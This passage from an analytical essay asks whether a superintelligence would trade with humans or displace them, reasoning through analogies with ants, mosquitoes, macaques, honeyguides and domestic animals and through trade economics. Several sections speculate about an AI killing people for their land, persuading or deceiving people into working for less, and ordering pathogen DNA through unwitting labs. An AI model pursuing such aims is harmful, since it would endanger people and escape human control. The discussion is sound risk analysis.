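Yudkowsky thinks the last condition is the one that leaves a superintelligence with no selfish reason to trade with people, because some technology could use fewer resources to do anything a human does. In the ant case, he counts genetically engineered colonies that eat less and demand a smaller share of the gain as such a technology. The essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* compares humanity to someone trying to sell a billionaire a cookie for $77 when he can buy one more cheaply elsewhere.

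One commenter accepted that people would meet the conditions on communication and useful tasks, and found the one on technology harder to predict, but was more worried about bargains. The commenter guessed that if an AI told people to leave their land or die, between 0.1 and 20 percent of them would devote themselves to sabotage. The commenter wouldn't offer intelligent ants such a deal if even one in a hundred might respond by chewing through electrical wires. But this is a harsh offer, and people would have much less reason to sabotage an AI that paid them well and left their homes alone.

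Yudkowsky's condition on technology is ambiguous. If it compares all the resources each method uses, it is too strict, because the hamburger trade fails the condition but still benefits both sides, with the human supplying the energy for the video. If it compares only the AI's own resources that each method uses, it is close to the delegation condition, and the AI should stop buying when the condition fails. Moving from the first comparison to the second requires assuming that the AI could have the human's resources for its own use.

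The fact that people don't trade with ants is no evidence that a superintelligence would find people too expensive, and explaining why ants are different doesn't show that it would find people worth paying. People have no cheap robots that can do everything an ant colony could do inside a wall, and roughly the same is true of many of the jobs on Grace's list. Trade with ants fails for other reasons, such as the lack of communication. A superintelligence might be able to communicate with people but have cheaper technology for the work they could do.

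Grace considers the objection that ants are a fair warning even if people don't trade with them because they can't communicate. On this view, a creature unable to communicate is just one kind of useless creature, so the treatment of ants still shows what happens to the powerless and useless. She thinks this is partly right, but that ants are an odd case to generalize from, because a creature nobody can talk to is more useless than one that merely lacks skills. This seems a sensible reason to be cautious about the analogy, but it mostly doesn't address the objector's fear. How people treat ants that are in the way depends on what the ants could do for them and how hard they are to remove, regardless of why the ants are useless.

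### Stored blood for mosquitoes

The dispute returned in November 2025, after Simon Lermen published a LessWrong post against the idea that comparative advantage would protect people from a superintelligence. He wrote that people wouldn't even consider a trade deal with ants and would either take their stuff or leave them alone. Lermen was responding to a website on which Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, showed how human and AI workers might divide up jobs. According to *on comparative advantage and agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lermen read far too much into the website and argued against a position nobody held.

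Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, replied to Lermen with the example of mosquitoes. If people could offer mosquitoes large amounts of stored blood in exchange for never biting a human again, the mosquitoes would get a reliable supply of food, and people would be rid of the bites and of many tropical diseases. Barnett argues that this deal doesn't happen because mosquitoes can't communicate or make commitments, not because they are less powerful. He thinks people would coordinate with mosquitoes if they could, just as human bodies already do with various microorganisms.

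Another commenter answered that people are becoming powerful enough to kill every mosquito and might do it even if they could trade with them. People hold back mainly because they have some love of nature and animals, which a superintelligence would not feel towards people. The commenter also doubted that people could coordinate with a superintelligence. Killing people or depriving them of resources would probably be quicker and easier for it than getting useful mental work out of them.

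Barnett replied that being able to do something doesn't make it the best choice. Killing every mosquito would be extremely difficult and would damage the environment, while supplying blood would be fairly easy, especially since most species could live on the blood of cattle or pigs. A rational agent picks the easiest way to reach its goal, which here would be trade, even if the agent cared nothing about mosquitoes. Technology may well make extermination easier, but it could also make stored blood easier to supply. Anyone who expects extermination to become the better option has to explain why technology would help it more.

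Suppose the blood costs $1 billion a year. A $20 billion fund earning 5 percent interest would pay for it forever, so extermination is cheaper only if it costs less than $20 billion. If new technology halves both costs, the same option is still cheaper. Barnett is therefore right that the choice depends on relative cost rather than feasibility.

But his deal may be more expensive than it looks, because mosquitoes with unlimited food would presumably multiply, as the sceptic about Bali said of ants. If their numbers doubled, the blood would cost $2 billion a year, and extermination would be the better choice at anything up to $40 billion. People would want the mosquitoes to limit their numbers as well as stop biting, and would need either every mosquito to comply or a way to deal with those that didn't. A common language wouldn't ensure compliance, because mosquitoes have no government that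 could agree to terms for all of them. People do have governments and companies, so an AI would at least have somebody to negotiate with.

The other commenter then argued that the analogy fails. Mosquitoes feed on human bodies, and the proposed deal rewards them for stopping. People can't feed on a superintelligence, but they would take up resources it could use, because they need space, sunlight for their plants and a suitable temperature. If it could get more value by using that space and energy for computer chips, it would want to be rid of them. The commenter also thought that people use many times more resources than it would take to kill them, and that the AI would have to kill them only once and would keep the benefit essentially for ever.

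The strongest point against the mosquito analogy is that people who stopped resisting an AI would still be living on land it could use. Mosquitoes that stopped biting would occupy very little that people want, so killing them would bring hardly any further benefit. Peace with people would be the better choice for the AI only if what they sold it were worth more to it each year than the land and energy they kept, or if the difference were too small to repay the cost of removing them. The commenter gave no figures for any of these amounts and took it as obvious that the AI would come out ahead.

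Barnett said he only wanted to refute the idea that a much more powerful party never trades with a weaker one and rationally wipes it out instead. He said applying the analysis to AI would require a much longer discussion, because he disagrees with most LessWrong readers about what future AIs will be like and doubts that "an ASI" (artificial superintelligence) is a meaningful concept. The mosquito deal is a thought experiment, so it can't prove that people would offer it or keep to it. But it makes his narrow claim plausible, because it describes a case in which the stronger side would save money by trading and the only obstacle is that there is no one to make an agreement with.

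Some commenters in the thread discussed whether a superintelligence would lack empathy. The one who had raised the subject was asked why they were so confident, and answered that empathy between very different minds is hard to define and that current training methods offer no predictable way to produce it. Another found current language models encouraging because they learn from human examples and show a good deal of emotional intelligence. A third pointed out that the answer didn't address the part of the question about why peaceful trade should be impossible without empathy. Neither the mosquito deal nor the delegation condition depends on empathy.

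Another commenter thought mosquitoes might be safer from extermination than their nuisance suggests, because wiping them out could have side effects such as a loss of pollination. The commenter added that people might be useful to a superintelligence in some similarly small way, but that this is not guaranteed.

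## Exchange with animals that understand rewards

Grace thinks people would trade with ants if the two could communicate. If communication were all that was missing, people should already be trading with the animals they can communicate with. Adam Smith thought animals didn't trade at all. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that nobody ever saw a dog make a "fair and deliberate exchange" of bones with another dog, or saw an animal use gestures and cries to tell another, "this is mine, that yours; I am willing to give this for that." He thought the human habit of exchange probably came from reason and speech. Two greyhounds chasing a hare may turn it towards each other as if they had a plan, but Smith thought they just happened to want the same hare at the same moment.

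Adam Smith was comparing dogs with other dogs. Dealings between animals and people are closer to the question about AI, because one side is much more capable than the other. They come in several forms:

- **Trade:** each side gives something in return for something else, and either may refuse and keep what it has.
- **Training:** one side changes the other's behaviour with rewards or punishments, on terms the trainer sets.
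- **Breeding for compliance:** people choose which animals reproduce, so that later generations are more willing to do what people want.
- **Mutualism:** both species benefit from what the other does, without any agreement.

These can overlap, since a trained dog may still refuse to sit. Asking what happens to an animal that refuses (its outside option) helps to tell them apart.

### Capuchins with a budget

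*How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos, 2006) quotes the remark about dogs, then describes an experiment in which captive capuchin monkeys learned to buy treats with aluminium discs. A monkey entered a test chamber and received a tray of 12 discs. Two experimenters stood on opposite sides of the chamber, each with a dish of food in one hand and the other hand open. The monkey put a disc in one experimenter's open hand and got the food from that experimenter's dish.

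Three monkeys first spent discs on apple or another food, either grapes or gelatin, at one piece per disc. The experimenters then doubled the apple each disc bought and cut the budget to nine or ten discs, so that each monkey could still afford roughly what it had bought before. All three got more apple, but this alone proves little, because a monkey that ignored the change and kept giving half its discs to each experimenter would have too. Two of the three also spent a larger share of their discs on apple, going from 47 to 69 percent and from 42 to 64 percent. The third stayed at about half and may not have noticed the price change.

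Responding to prices doesn't require much understanding of trade. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which rats and pigeons with a limited number of lever presses also reacted to price changes largely as economists would predict.

Five monkeys then chose between experimenters who differed in how much apple they showed and how much they gave. In the table, "one or two" means an equal chance of either.

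| Experimenter A | Experimenter B | Share of trades with A |
|---|---|---|
| Shows one piece, gives one | Shows two, gives one or two | 13% |
| Shows one, gives one or two | Shows two, gives one or two | 71% |
| Shows one, gives one | Shows two, gives one | 79% |

In the last two rows, both experimenters gave the same amount on average, yet the monkeys mostly avoided the one who took some food away after showing it. Chen and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

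The monkeys had to learn each new set of terms by experience. With the choice in the second row, they took 9 to 13 sessions to settle on a preference. At 12 trades a session, that is 108 to 156 trades, not counting several earlier days of practice in which only one experimenter was available at a time. Rewards can communicate the terms of a trade, but much more slowly than language. One could explain the same choice to a person in two sentences.

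These exchanges count as trade in a narrow sense. The monkeys entered the chamber voluntarily, had plenty of other food, and could decline either offer. But the experimenters had given them the discs, set the prices, and kept them in captivity whether or not they traded. The experimenters gained data from the exchanges and didn't need the discs.

### Macaques that ransom sunglasses

Wild long-tailed macaques around the Uluwatu Temple in Bali steal glasses, hats, shoes and phones from visitors and return them for food, an exchange that no scientist taught them. *Cohort dominance rank and "robbing and bartering" among subadult male long-tailed macaques* describes a typical sequence in which a monkey takes an object and keeps it until a person offers food. At Uluwatu, that person usually works for the temple.

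Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*, filmed these encounters on 273 days in a population of 333 monkeys. They ranked stolen objects by how often people tried to get them back, which was 8 percent of the time for empty containers, 91 percent for glasses, and 99 percent for electronic devices and wallets. Adult monkeys completed 92 percent of the exchanges they began, compared with 72 percent for juveniles, who sometimes ran off with the object or damaged it.

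The researchers tested whether the monkeys knew what people valued by putting a hat or shoe at one end of a tray and a phone or pair of glasses at the other. Five adults, five subadults and five juveniles each made 16 choices. Adults took the more valuable object in 70 of 80 choices and subadults in 68. Juveniles took it in 45, which could easily be chance.

The older monkeys also got better terms for more valuable objects. When they held a phone or glasses, they waited for people to offer more food, and they more often collected several food items before letting go of the object. Adults were also more likely to reject the food they liked least. People presumably offer more for a phone than for a flip-flop, which may explain some of this difference. Leca and colleagues had expected monkeys with valuable objects to turn down more offers before accepting a different kind of food, but found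 no such difference.

When a monkey steals a visitor's glasses and returns them for food, "ransom" describes the encounter better than "trade". The exchange after the theft is a trade, because either side may refuse and both prefer it to leaving things as they are. But a visitor who gets a $200 pair of glasses back for an egg has only recovered what they had before the theft. Over the whole encounter, the monkey gains an egg, and the people lose an egg and some time. Some LessWrong commenters imagined a similar offer from ants, who would leave a house for less than the price of poison.

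The macaques are still evidence that a much weaker party can get a stronger one to trade with it, even without language. They hold things that people want back undamaged and would find difficult to take by force. People who controlled a power station or a mine might have similar leverage over an AI for a while, though an AI that expected this could try to prevent them from controlling such things.

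### Honeyguides and honey-hunters

Greater honeyguides, wild birds of sub-Saharan Africa, eat beeswax and know where bees' nests are, but they need help to open them. People can calm the bees with smoke and chop open the tree, but often can't find the nest. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* describes how honey-hunters attract a bird with loud sounds, and the bird answers with a chattering call and flies towards a nest. After the harvest, the bird eats the wax the hunters leave behind. The biologist Claire Spottiswoode told Smithsonian Magazine that this was "an exchange of information for skills."

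Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique attract honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether the call has a specific meaning for the birds or only signals that people are nearby, a possibility Grant notes in *Man and Bird Chat While Honey Hunting*. On experimental honey hunts, they played recordings of the call, of hunters shouting other words, and of another bird species. The traditional call raised the chance of being led by a honeyguide from about 33 to 66 percent, and the overall chance of finding a bees' nest that way from 17 to 54 percent.

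The call differs from place to place. Hadza honey-hunters in Tanzania use a melodic whistle instead. Spottiswoode and Wood (2023), in *Culturally-determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, tried both calls in both countries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Successful honey-hunters know how to communicate with wild birds*, birds in Tanzania were over three times as likely to cooperate after the Hadza whistle as after the Yao call, and birds in Mozambique were almost twice as likely to do so after the Yao call as after the whistle. Differences in how well the sounds carried did not explain this, so the birds probably learn the local signal. Hunters then have a reason to keep to the local call, because they will find fewer nests with another one.

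No one trains honeyguides. The University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016) contrasts them with the dogs, falcons and cormorants that people have domesticated or taught to help them find food. Honeyguides and hunters are both free to ignore the other's signals.

However, neither side makes a promise that the other can enforce. Stories from several African cultures say that a honeyguide cheated of its wax will lead the hunter to a lion or a snake. Lloyd‐Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025), in *To Bees or Not to Bees*, looked for evidence of this in Mozambique. In 2018, four of 108 guided hunts ended at an animal other than bees: three at snakes and one at a dead galago, a small primate. Hunts in the same area during the week before these four were not significantly less likely to have produced wax for the birds than those before seven hunts that led to bees. With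 only 11 hunts to compare, the researchers could have missed a real difference, and the earlier hunts may have involved different birds. They think the birds most likely misremembered what was at the spot.

Better evidence against punishment comes from places where hunters deliberately withhold wax so that a hungry bird will lead them to another nest. Lloyd‐Jones and colleagues report no sign that honeyguides there are less cooperative. Yao hunters do leave wax, and all 21 whom the researchers asked said they did so to keep the birds guiding them. Their belief may help the birds as a group even if no bird punishes hunters.

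Some honey-hunters promise honeyguides a share of the honey. *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* reports that 74 of 77 honey-hunters who used the birds made sounds to keep a bird's attention while following it. About a third of those 74 said or sang words, including "show me the honey, I will harvest and save some for you." The bird presumably doesn't understand the offer, but it guides the hunters anyway.

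By the definitions above, this is mutualism, because the two sides do not agree on a share and the hunter alone decides how much wax to leave. Both still gain, as they would from trade, and a single signal makes that gain about three times as likely. This supports Grace's view that a little communication can be very valuable. The signal works because the bird already wants the nest open, and no known call would persuade a honeyguide to look for something of no use to it. An AI that needed people to do something unfamiliar couldn't rely on a shared interest of this kind.

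### Bees and weaver ants

People also use insects, with even less communication. Beekeepers blow smoke into a hive before opening it. One LessWrong commenter who keeps bees described this as a lie, because the bees react as if a fire were coming. They fill up on honey in case they have to leave, which makes them less able and less inclined to sting. The beekeeper influences the bees by sending them a signal, without offering them anything in exchange.

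The same commenter pointed out that bees have something like an outside option, because a colony can leave if the beekeeper doesn't make the hive more attractive than other places it might go. When another participant suggested that people trade with bees, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on technology and statistics, replied by listing ways that beekeepers limit the bees' choices. Beekeepers breed the bees, sometimes by artificial insemination, move the hives, keep colonies small enough not to swarm, take the honey and replace it with cheap syrup, and kill queens that cause trouble. He quoted the bee biologist Thomas Seeley as saying that nobody disputes that free-living bees have an easier life.

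The economist Steven Cheung studied beekeepers and growers in Washington State for *The Fable of the Bees* (1973) and found that they already made contracts with each other. Economists had been using bees and orchards as an example of benefits that go unpaid, because the bees pollinate the grower's trees and the trees feed the beekeeper's bees. The contracts covered matters such as the number and strength of the colonies, the dates of delivery and removal, and protection from pesticides. Growers tended to pay more when the crop produced little honey, since the beekeeper then earned less from selling it.

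The contracts show that pollination is valuable enough to pay for and that people can measure it. But growers pay the beekeeper. The bees get a hive and a field of flowers because they need both to work. A shared language would let bees ask for more, but growers would have no reason to pay them as long as the beekeeper could supply them anyway.

Weaver ants do a similar job in orchards by hunting other insects. Citrus growers in southern China have long bought the ants' nests, hung them in their trees and run bamboo between the branches so that the ants can cross. The grower gets fewer pests, and the ants get a good place to hunt. People arranged this mutualism, but the trade is between the grower and whoever sold the nest.

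### Gwern's objection

In reply to Grace's essay, Gwern argued more generally that people communicate with many animals and put them to good use, and that some of these animals even understand payment and exchange. He thinks research in animal psychology has made Adam Smith's remark about dogs out of date. Vampire bats, for example, share food with one another and keep track of which bats refuse to return the favour. Yet instead of trading with the animals they use, people own them, train them, and breed the ones that obey.

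Gwern gives the example of Lassie, the collie of film and television. Her trainer may earn millions, but Lassie gets a biscuit and a scratch behind the ears. If she misbehaves, people can breed a better-behaved dog. Gwern also wrote that the Syrian wild ass was uncooperative to ride, and that people drove it to extinction after they found that horses were better.

He also mentioned chimpanzees, which are far more intelligent than ants and can learn to exchange things with people. He thought no service a chimpanzee could perform was worth more than $20,000 a year, while keeping one is expensive and it might badly injure someone. Under the delegation condition, the work would have to be worth more than the upkeep, the supervision and the expected cost of an attack. Gwern added that people also don't trade with many other humans, and that one person can easily do millions of dollars' worth of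 damage.

The wild ass is weaker evidence than it seems. The last known Syrian wild asses died in the 1920s, thousands of years after people in the region began using horses, and hunters with guns probably killed the last of them. Once the species was no longer useful, people had no economic reason to protect it, but that alone didn't cause its extinction. The rest of the objection is stronger because it draws on ordinary dealings with domestic animals. Anyone who has taught a dog to sit for a biscuit has communicated with it about a reward, yet most owners would not say that the dog was free to refuse the arrangement and live elsewhere.

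One commenter answered with the example of his own dog, which ate deer droppings. Because this could lead to expensive vet visits, he would gladly have given the dog many treats to stop, but he had no way to explain the deal. Suppose the habit costs $300 a year and the dog would give it up for $50 worth of treats. A deal would save the owner $250. If training the dog to stop took 20 hours, which the owner valued at $20 each, it would cost $400, and he would put up with the habit for at least a year. Here the lack of communication does prevent an exchange that both sides would like.

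Others pointed out that training can sometimes change an animal's behaviour without a deal. New Zealand has a programme that uses punishment to teach dogs to avoid kiwis, and owners can use treats to teach a dog to do something other than bark at the doorbell. But a trainer normally has to be there to deliver the reward or punishment soon after the behaviour. With a deal, the owner could stay at home and reward the dog at the end of the month, provided the dog could understand a promise about the future and the owner could find out whether it had kept its side of the deal.

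Gwern accepted that such exchanges happen and said he had made some with his cat. He compared an owned animal's life to life in a Stalinist economy, where a few markets exist but the state decides nearly everything. This seems the right way to reconcile the two arguments, because better communication would add some deals between owners and dogs, but the owner would still decide where the dog lived and whether it had puppies. One participant noted that slavery wasn't trade even though slave owners shared a language with the people they enslaved.

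Another commenter, Andy McKenzie, objected that Gwern's picture left out affection. People spend a lot of money on their pets' welfare, and many grieve when a pet dies. McKenzie compared this to how families share things without trading. He also came to agree that people probably wouldn't allow free trade with dogs even if dogs could talk, because they would worry about exploitation. Affection can clearly make an owned animal's life good, but it is a different reason from self-interest for treating the weaker party well, so someone who expects an AI to trade out of self-interest can't count on it.

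Domestication is not trade by the definition used here, because no animal could refuse it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it might be a trade made by the species over evolutionary time. Domestic animals far outnumber their wild relatives, even if many individuals live worse lives. But a larger population does not compensate a hen in a crowded shed. A similar arrangement with an AI might leave many people alive on terms that few of them would have chosen.

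In the most hopeful reply, one participant suggested that the wolves that became the first dogs may have made a good bargain by joining human camps. They ate and slept better in a more capable pack and lost little freedom. The details are unknown, but the idea is plausible, since early people had no fences and a wolf that disliked the arrangement could presumably leave. Another participant was not reassured, because the bargain ended as people grew more powerful, and an AI's power might grow much faster than human power did.

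If this account of early dogs is right, it counts against the idea that communication is what makes the stronger side give something in return. Dogs today follow human words and gestures at least as well as those early wolves could have, but they have less say over how they live because they lost the ability to leave and feed themselves. People dealing with an AI would start with much more than the wolves had, including farms, governments and written records of how wolves were domesticated, but they would need to keep some way of living without the AI to be able to refuse its terms.

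## What a shared language adds and what it leaves out

A dog can learn that sitting earns a biscuit, but its owner can't offer it a reward at the end of the month for leaving deer droppings alone. People and a superintelligence would not have this problem, because AI systems already learn human languages from human writing. Whether a shared language would be enough for trade depends on what the two sides have to communicate. The table lists five purposes of communication and whether words alone can serve them.

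| Job | Are words enough? |
|---|---|
| Making an offer | Yes, and gestures often are too |
| Describing the task | Mostly, if both sides have the concepts |
| Stating the quality wanted | Only for standards that both sides can apply |
| Promising | No, the other side also needs a reason to believe the promise |
| Settling disputes | No, the parties also need a remedy, or a judge whom both accept |

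A shared language helps more at the start of a deal than at the end. Builders can easily promise to finish a boat by spring, whether or not they mean it, so a buyer learns little from the promise unless the builder would lose something by breaking it.

### Trade without speech

Some deals can be made without words. Herodotus, a Greek historian of the fifth century BC, describes how merchants from Carthage, in what is now Tunisia, traded with a people on the African coast beyond the Strait of Gibraltar. The merchants laid out their goods on the beach, went back to their ships and made smoke. When the local people saw it, they came to the shore, put down gold for the goods and withdrew. The merchants then came ashore to look at the gold. If they thought it was enough, they took it and left. If not, they went back on board and waited while the local people added gold until the merchants were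 satisfied. According to Herodotus, neither side cheated. The merchants didn't touch the gold until it matched the value of the goods, and the local people didn't touch the goods until the merchants had taken the gold.

Herodotus heard this story from the Carthaginians. The procedure is plausible, and the macaques at Uluwatu complete a similar exchange, though some historians doubt that silent trade ever worked so neatly. In silent trade, both sides could see the goods and judge their quality, so neither had to describe a task or a standard. Neither had to promise anything, because nothing was due later, and either could leave if it disliked the terms.

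The method works only for things that already exist. A merchant who wanted the gold beaten into thin sheets, or twice as much of it the following summer, had no way to ask. The method also depends on neither side stealing the goods left unguarded on the beach, which a common language would not have guaranteed. An AI and a person could swap finished goods this way, with hardly any machine time used for explanation, but language matters more when one side wants work done to order.

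### What language barriers cost human traders

Countries that share a language trade more with each other. *The language effect in international trade* (Egger and Lassmann, 2012) collected 701 estimates of this effect from 81 academic articles. On average, a common official or spoken language directly increased trade by 44 percent. The estimates come from gravity models, which predict trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and other features such as a common language.

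If trade falls by about 7 percent for every 1 percent rise in the cost of trading, a fairly common assumption, then the 44 percent means that lacking a common language acts like a tax of about 5 percent. The exchange of hamburgers for a video halved both sides' costs, so both would still easily benefit from it after such a tax.

The true effect of being able to talk may be smaller still. Egger and Lassmann (2014) warn in *The Causal Impact of Common Native Language on International Trade* that the usual estimates also include the effects of other things that countries with a common language tend to share, such as religion or legal institutions. They tried to isolate one part of the effect by comparing places within Switzerland, where internal language borders separate, for instance, areas where most people grow up speaking German from areas where most grow up speaking French. Near the border,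 though, people tend to speak both languages well because they learn them at school and use them in daily life.

Swiss customs records for January 2006 to June 2011 cover more than 100 million import transactions and include each importer's address. They show that places near the border bought more from the neighbouring country that shared their language. A shared native language raised that country's share of a postcode's imports by 16 percentage points by value and 19 points by number of transactions. The effect on value is about a quarter of what the usual method gives with the same data.

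People on both sides of the border could talk to the exporters, so the ability to talk probably explains little of this effect. Egger and Lassmann suggest that a common native language brings trust and knowledge of the other side's habits, or that people prefer the products of their own culture. An AI trained on writing from every country might know everyone's habits. But if importers prefer native speakers because they trust them, fluency alone might not earn an AI the same trust.

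The Swiss study also found that a common native language had no effect on the value or quantity of each transaction. It seems to help trade start, and Egger and Lassmann take these results as a sign that it lowers the fixed cost of entering a market, which resembles Dahlman's set-up cost.

The online marketplace eBay provides better evidence about translation itself. In 2014, it introduced new software to translate the titles of American listings into Spanish for buyers in Latin America. According to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, experts found 90 percent of the new titles acceptable, compared with 82 percent before. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, found that the new software increased exports by 10.9 percent. They compared listings with longer and shorter titles before and after the change, since a buyer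 gains more from a good translation when the title is long. Each additional word in the title raised the gain in trade by about 1 percent.

The three economists compared whole countries in the study's *Online Appendix* (2019) and found somewhat larger effects:

- American exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17.5 percent relative to exports elsewhere, a figure that includes the effect of translating buyers' search terms.
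- British exports to France, Italy and Spain rose by 13.9 percent.
- Exports from English-speaking countries to Russia rose by 17.1 percent, though the sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea make this figure less reliable.

The appendix also contains a small model of which trades a language barrier prevents. A buyer purchases an item only if it is worth more to them than the price plus the trouble of understanding the listing. A buyer who values a $10 item at $12 will not buy it if understanding the listing is $3 worth of trouble, but will if it is only $1 worth. A buyer who values a $100 item at $120 will buy it in either case.

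Better translation should therefore help cheap items most, and in the Latin American comparison it did. Exports rose by 19.3 percent for items under $10 and by 13.4 percent for items at $200 or more. They also rose more for products that differ from one another (18.7 percent) than for standard ones (12.5 percent), presumably because buyers need more detail when products differ.

Translation software has improved greatly since 2014, but forecasts of its effect on trade are easier to find than measurements. A study reported by the European Commission projects that machine translation could add up to €300 billion to trade within the European Union for small and medium-sized firms that already trade internationally. This is much weaker evidence than the eBay results because it projects what firms could sell if they offered their content in more languages.

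These percentages do not apply directly to trade between humans and a superintelligence. They describe increases in trade that was already taking place, so they don't show whether a shared language can start trade where there is none. An American seller and a Mexican buyer also share nearly all their concepts, so the buyer knows what a wool jacket is for once the words are translated correctly. The jacket usually exists already, like the goods on the beach, so the buyer doesn't have to explain how to make it.

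Translation on eBay also did only some of the five jobs. It helped with offers, descriptions and quality, while eBay itself took payments, heard complaints and refunded buyers whose purchases never arrived. Brynjolfsson told MIT News that few other changes were needed for the company to benefit, and he warned against generalizing from such a case. Even with perfect translation, a human and a superintelligence would have no intermediary like eBay. They would also differ in power far more than an eBay buyer and seller, who can each refuse a deal.

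### The concept gap

A superintelligence might speak fluent English and still fail to make itself understood. It would presumably think with many concepts that no human has, and it might need those concepts to describe most of the work it wants done. If so, people could not understand the description or do the work.

Grace replies that the weaker side doesn't need to share all the stronger side's ideas, and this applies to skilled work as well as simple requests. A worker has to understand the instructions and be able to tell good work from bad, but often doesn't need to know the work's purpose. A surveyor's assistant can hold a pole on a marked spot without knowing any trigonometry.

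Not knowing the purpose causes trouble when something unexpected happens. If the marked spot is under water, an assistant who knows what the measurement is for may be able to choose another spot, but one who doesn't has to ask. How much trouble the concept gap causes an AI therefore depends on how often problems arise that the instructions didn't cover.

The LessWrong commenter who doubted that ants could reason about the future thought people might similarly lack some concept they would need for a deal with a superintelligent AI. Nobody can rule this out, since people could not name a concept they lack. But the gap would prevent only the deals that depend on that concept, just as someone who doesn't know what a mortgage is can still rent a room.

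### Well-defined swaps and open-ended jobs

Ben Pace, a LessWrong participant, could imagine buying wood from intelligent ants but not employing them. He expects such trade to work only when the terms are very well defined. In employment as Coase described it, the employer settles the details later, so the employee often has to guess what the employer would want. Much of the understanding this requires is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't fully put it into words.

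Suppose an AI wants rock from under a mountain pass. It orders a core ten metres long and five centimetres wide from a marked spot, in labelled pieces, by the end of June. A drilling crew understands the whole order, and anyone with a tape measure can check most of it. Say explaining the job takes 1 second of machine time, checking it takes 1 second, and the payment is worth 5 seconds. If the AI would need 30 seconds of machine time to do the drilling with its own equipment, it saves 23 seconds by hiring the crew.

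Now suppose the AI wants someone to run a building site on the pass for a year and deal with whatever comes up. Doing the job itself would again take the AI 30 seconds. Explaining the job takes 4 seconds, checking takes 1 and the payment takes 5, which leaves 20 seconds for answering the manager's questions, or 40 questions at half a second each.

If 200 unexpected problems come up during the year, whether the AI gains or loses time depends on what it is building. On a hospital site, an experienced manager might solve 180 of them alone, and the AI would gain 10 seconds. On a project whose purpose no human can grasp, the same manager might have to ask about all 200, and the AI would lose 80 seconds. These figures are invented, but they show how the same person, speaking the same language, can be worth hiring for one project and not for another.

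The manager of the hospital site has the kind of open-ended job that Pace would not give to ants. People are good at such jobs when they share or at least recognize the aim, such as calming a frightened patient or getting a village to agree on a road. Pace's distinction is therefore a better guide to projects that only the AI understands. Even in those projects, the AI could write rules in advance for the problems it expects, though it would use machine time on some rules that nobody needed.

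The commenter who compared ants to a contract research organization was replying to Pace. A drug company's order to such a laboratory might specify the structure of each molecule, the amount and the purity. Both sides can measure purity, so the order defines the task and the quality in terms they share. The commenter said people tend to think these laboratories are fairly competent at the specific task but less good at strategy, and so hire them only for well-defined work.

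The example of contract laboratories suggests that people could be useful to an AI without understanding its aims. These laboratories do difficult work, and clients pay well for it. But the client's own chemists have to choose the compounds, and an AI would have to do the equivalent planning itself.

Not knowing the purpose of the work can also endanger the people doing it. The same commenter imagined a hostile AI ordering DNA from a laboratory that did not know it was helping to make a pathogen. Many DNA suppliers already screen orders for this reason. A cautious supplier would want to know what an unusual order was for, and a superintelligence with a harmless project might be unable to give an answer that any human could check. The deal could then fail even though the laboratory understood the order and could have filled it.

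### Who pays for the translation

If people wanted to trade with ants, they would have to do all the work of learning to communicate, because ants can't learn a human language. One LessWrong commenter suspected that the main obstacle is that this would take too much effort, rather than that it is impossible. An AI would not need to make this effort with people, since it would already know their languages. It would still have to put each request into terms a human could use, or leave the human to work out what it meant.

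Suppose clear instructions take the AI 2 seconds of machine time to write and a person one hour to absorb. A terse note takes the AI 0.2 seconds and the person ten hours. If the person's time is worth $30 an hour, the total cost of communicating depends on the value of machine time as follows:

| Value of machine time | Clear instructions | Terse note |
|---|---|---|
| $10 a second | $50 | $302 |
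| $150 a second | $330 | $330 |
| $1,000 a second | $2,030 | $500 |

Trade is cheaper if the AI simplifies its requests when its time is worth less than $150 a second and leaves more of the work to the human when it is worth more. The AI may end up paying either way, because a sensible person will charge more for a job that includes ten hours of puzzling over the request. A superintelligence would probably be very good at writing for human readers, which favours clear instructions. It could also reuse them, much as eBay used one translation system for all its listings.

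An AI can simplify its instructions by cutting jargon and background, but it has to keep any condition that determines whether the work is any good. If a machine works with only one of its thousand possible settings, the instructions have to identify that setting. An AI that left it out would spend more time on repairs than it saved on the explanation.

### Talking without trading

A shared language would also give an AI ways to get what it wants without paying for it. The commenter who thought communication with ants too costly added that people already communicate with ants in one way, by making poison taste delicious. Another participant argued that people change their views easily when they hear the right argument, so anything smarter than people could convince them that doing what it wanted was right, without trading. This participant noted that charities already persuade people to give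 money away.

Persuasion probably can't fully replace pay. People who believe in a cause still have to eat, so an AI that wanted their full-time work would have to make sure someone fed them. Deception also becomes harder once people catch the AI deceiving them, because they will doubt its next offer. But an AI that could talk people into working for less would have little reason to offer more, so a shared language could make the trade possible but also lower people's share of the gain.

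Current AI systems offer a test of whether language is enough for trade. Max H, a LessWrong user, pointed out in 2023, in response to the dispute about ants, that huge numbers of people talk to these systems but almost nobody trades with them. People pay OpenAI for access to ChatGPT, but they can't pay the model itself to do a task or do it better, at least in a way that the model understands and enforces. Max H also asked what the model would trade for. In his view, an AI program that negotiates or pays for things on someone else's behalf isn't trading for itself unless it keeps a fee.

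The LessWrong commenter Max H thought that AI systems lacked the coherence and awareness of their own situation needed to own and trade things. This explains less of why people don't trade with AI than it did in 2023, because the systems of 2026 can keep working towards a goal for much longer. Company ownership of the systems explains more. A model may refuse a request, but it can't take its work to another company, and its owner collects the payment, as a beekeeper does for pollination. Another LessWrong commenter wrote that AI depends on people for power and data, so people dictate terms to it instead of trading.

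The observation is good evidence that a common language is not enough for trade. It is weaker evidence about trade with a superintelligence, because today humans are the stronger side and AI systems own no property. Humans have lasting wants, remember promises, and can own what they earn, so an AI could pay a human in a way that humans can't currently pay an AI. But a wage is worth having only if the worker can keep it, which would depend on whether the superintelligence respected human property.

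## The cost of slow and error-prone partners

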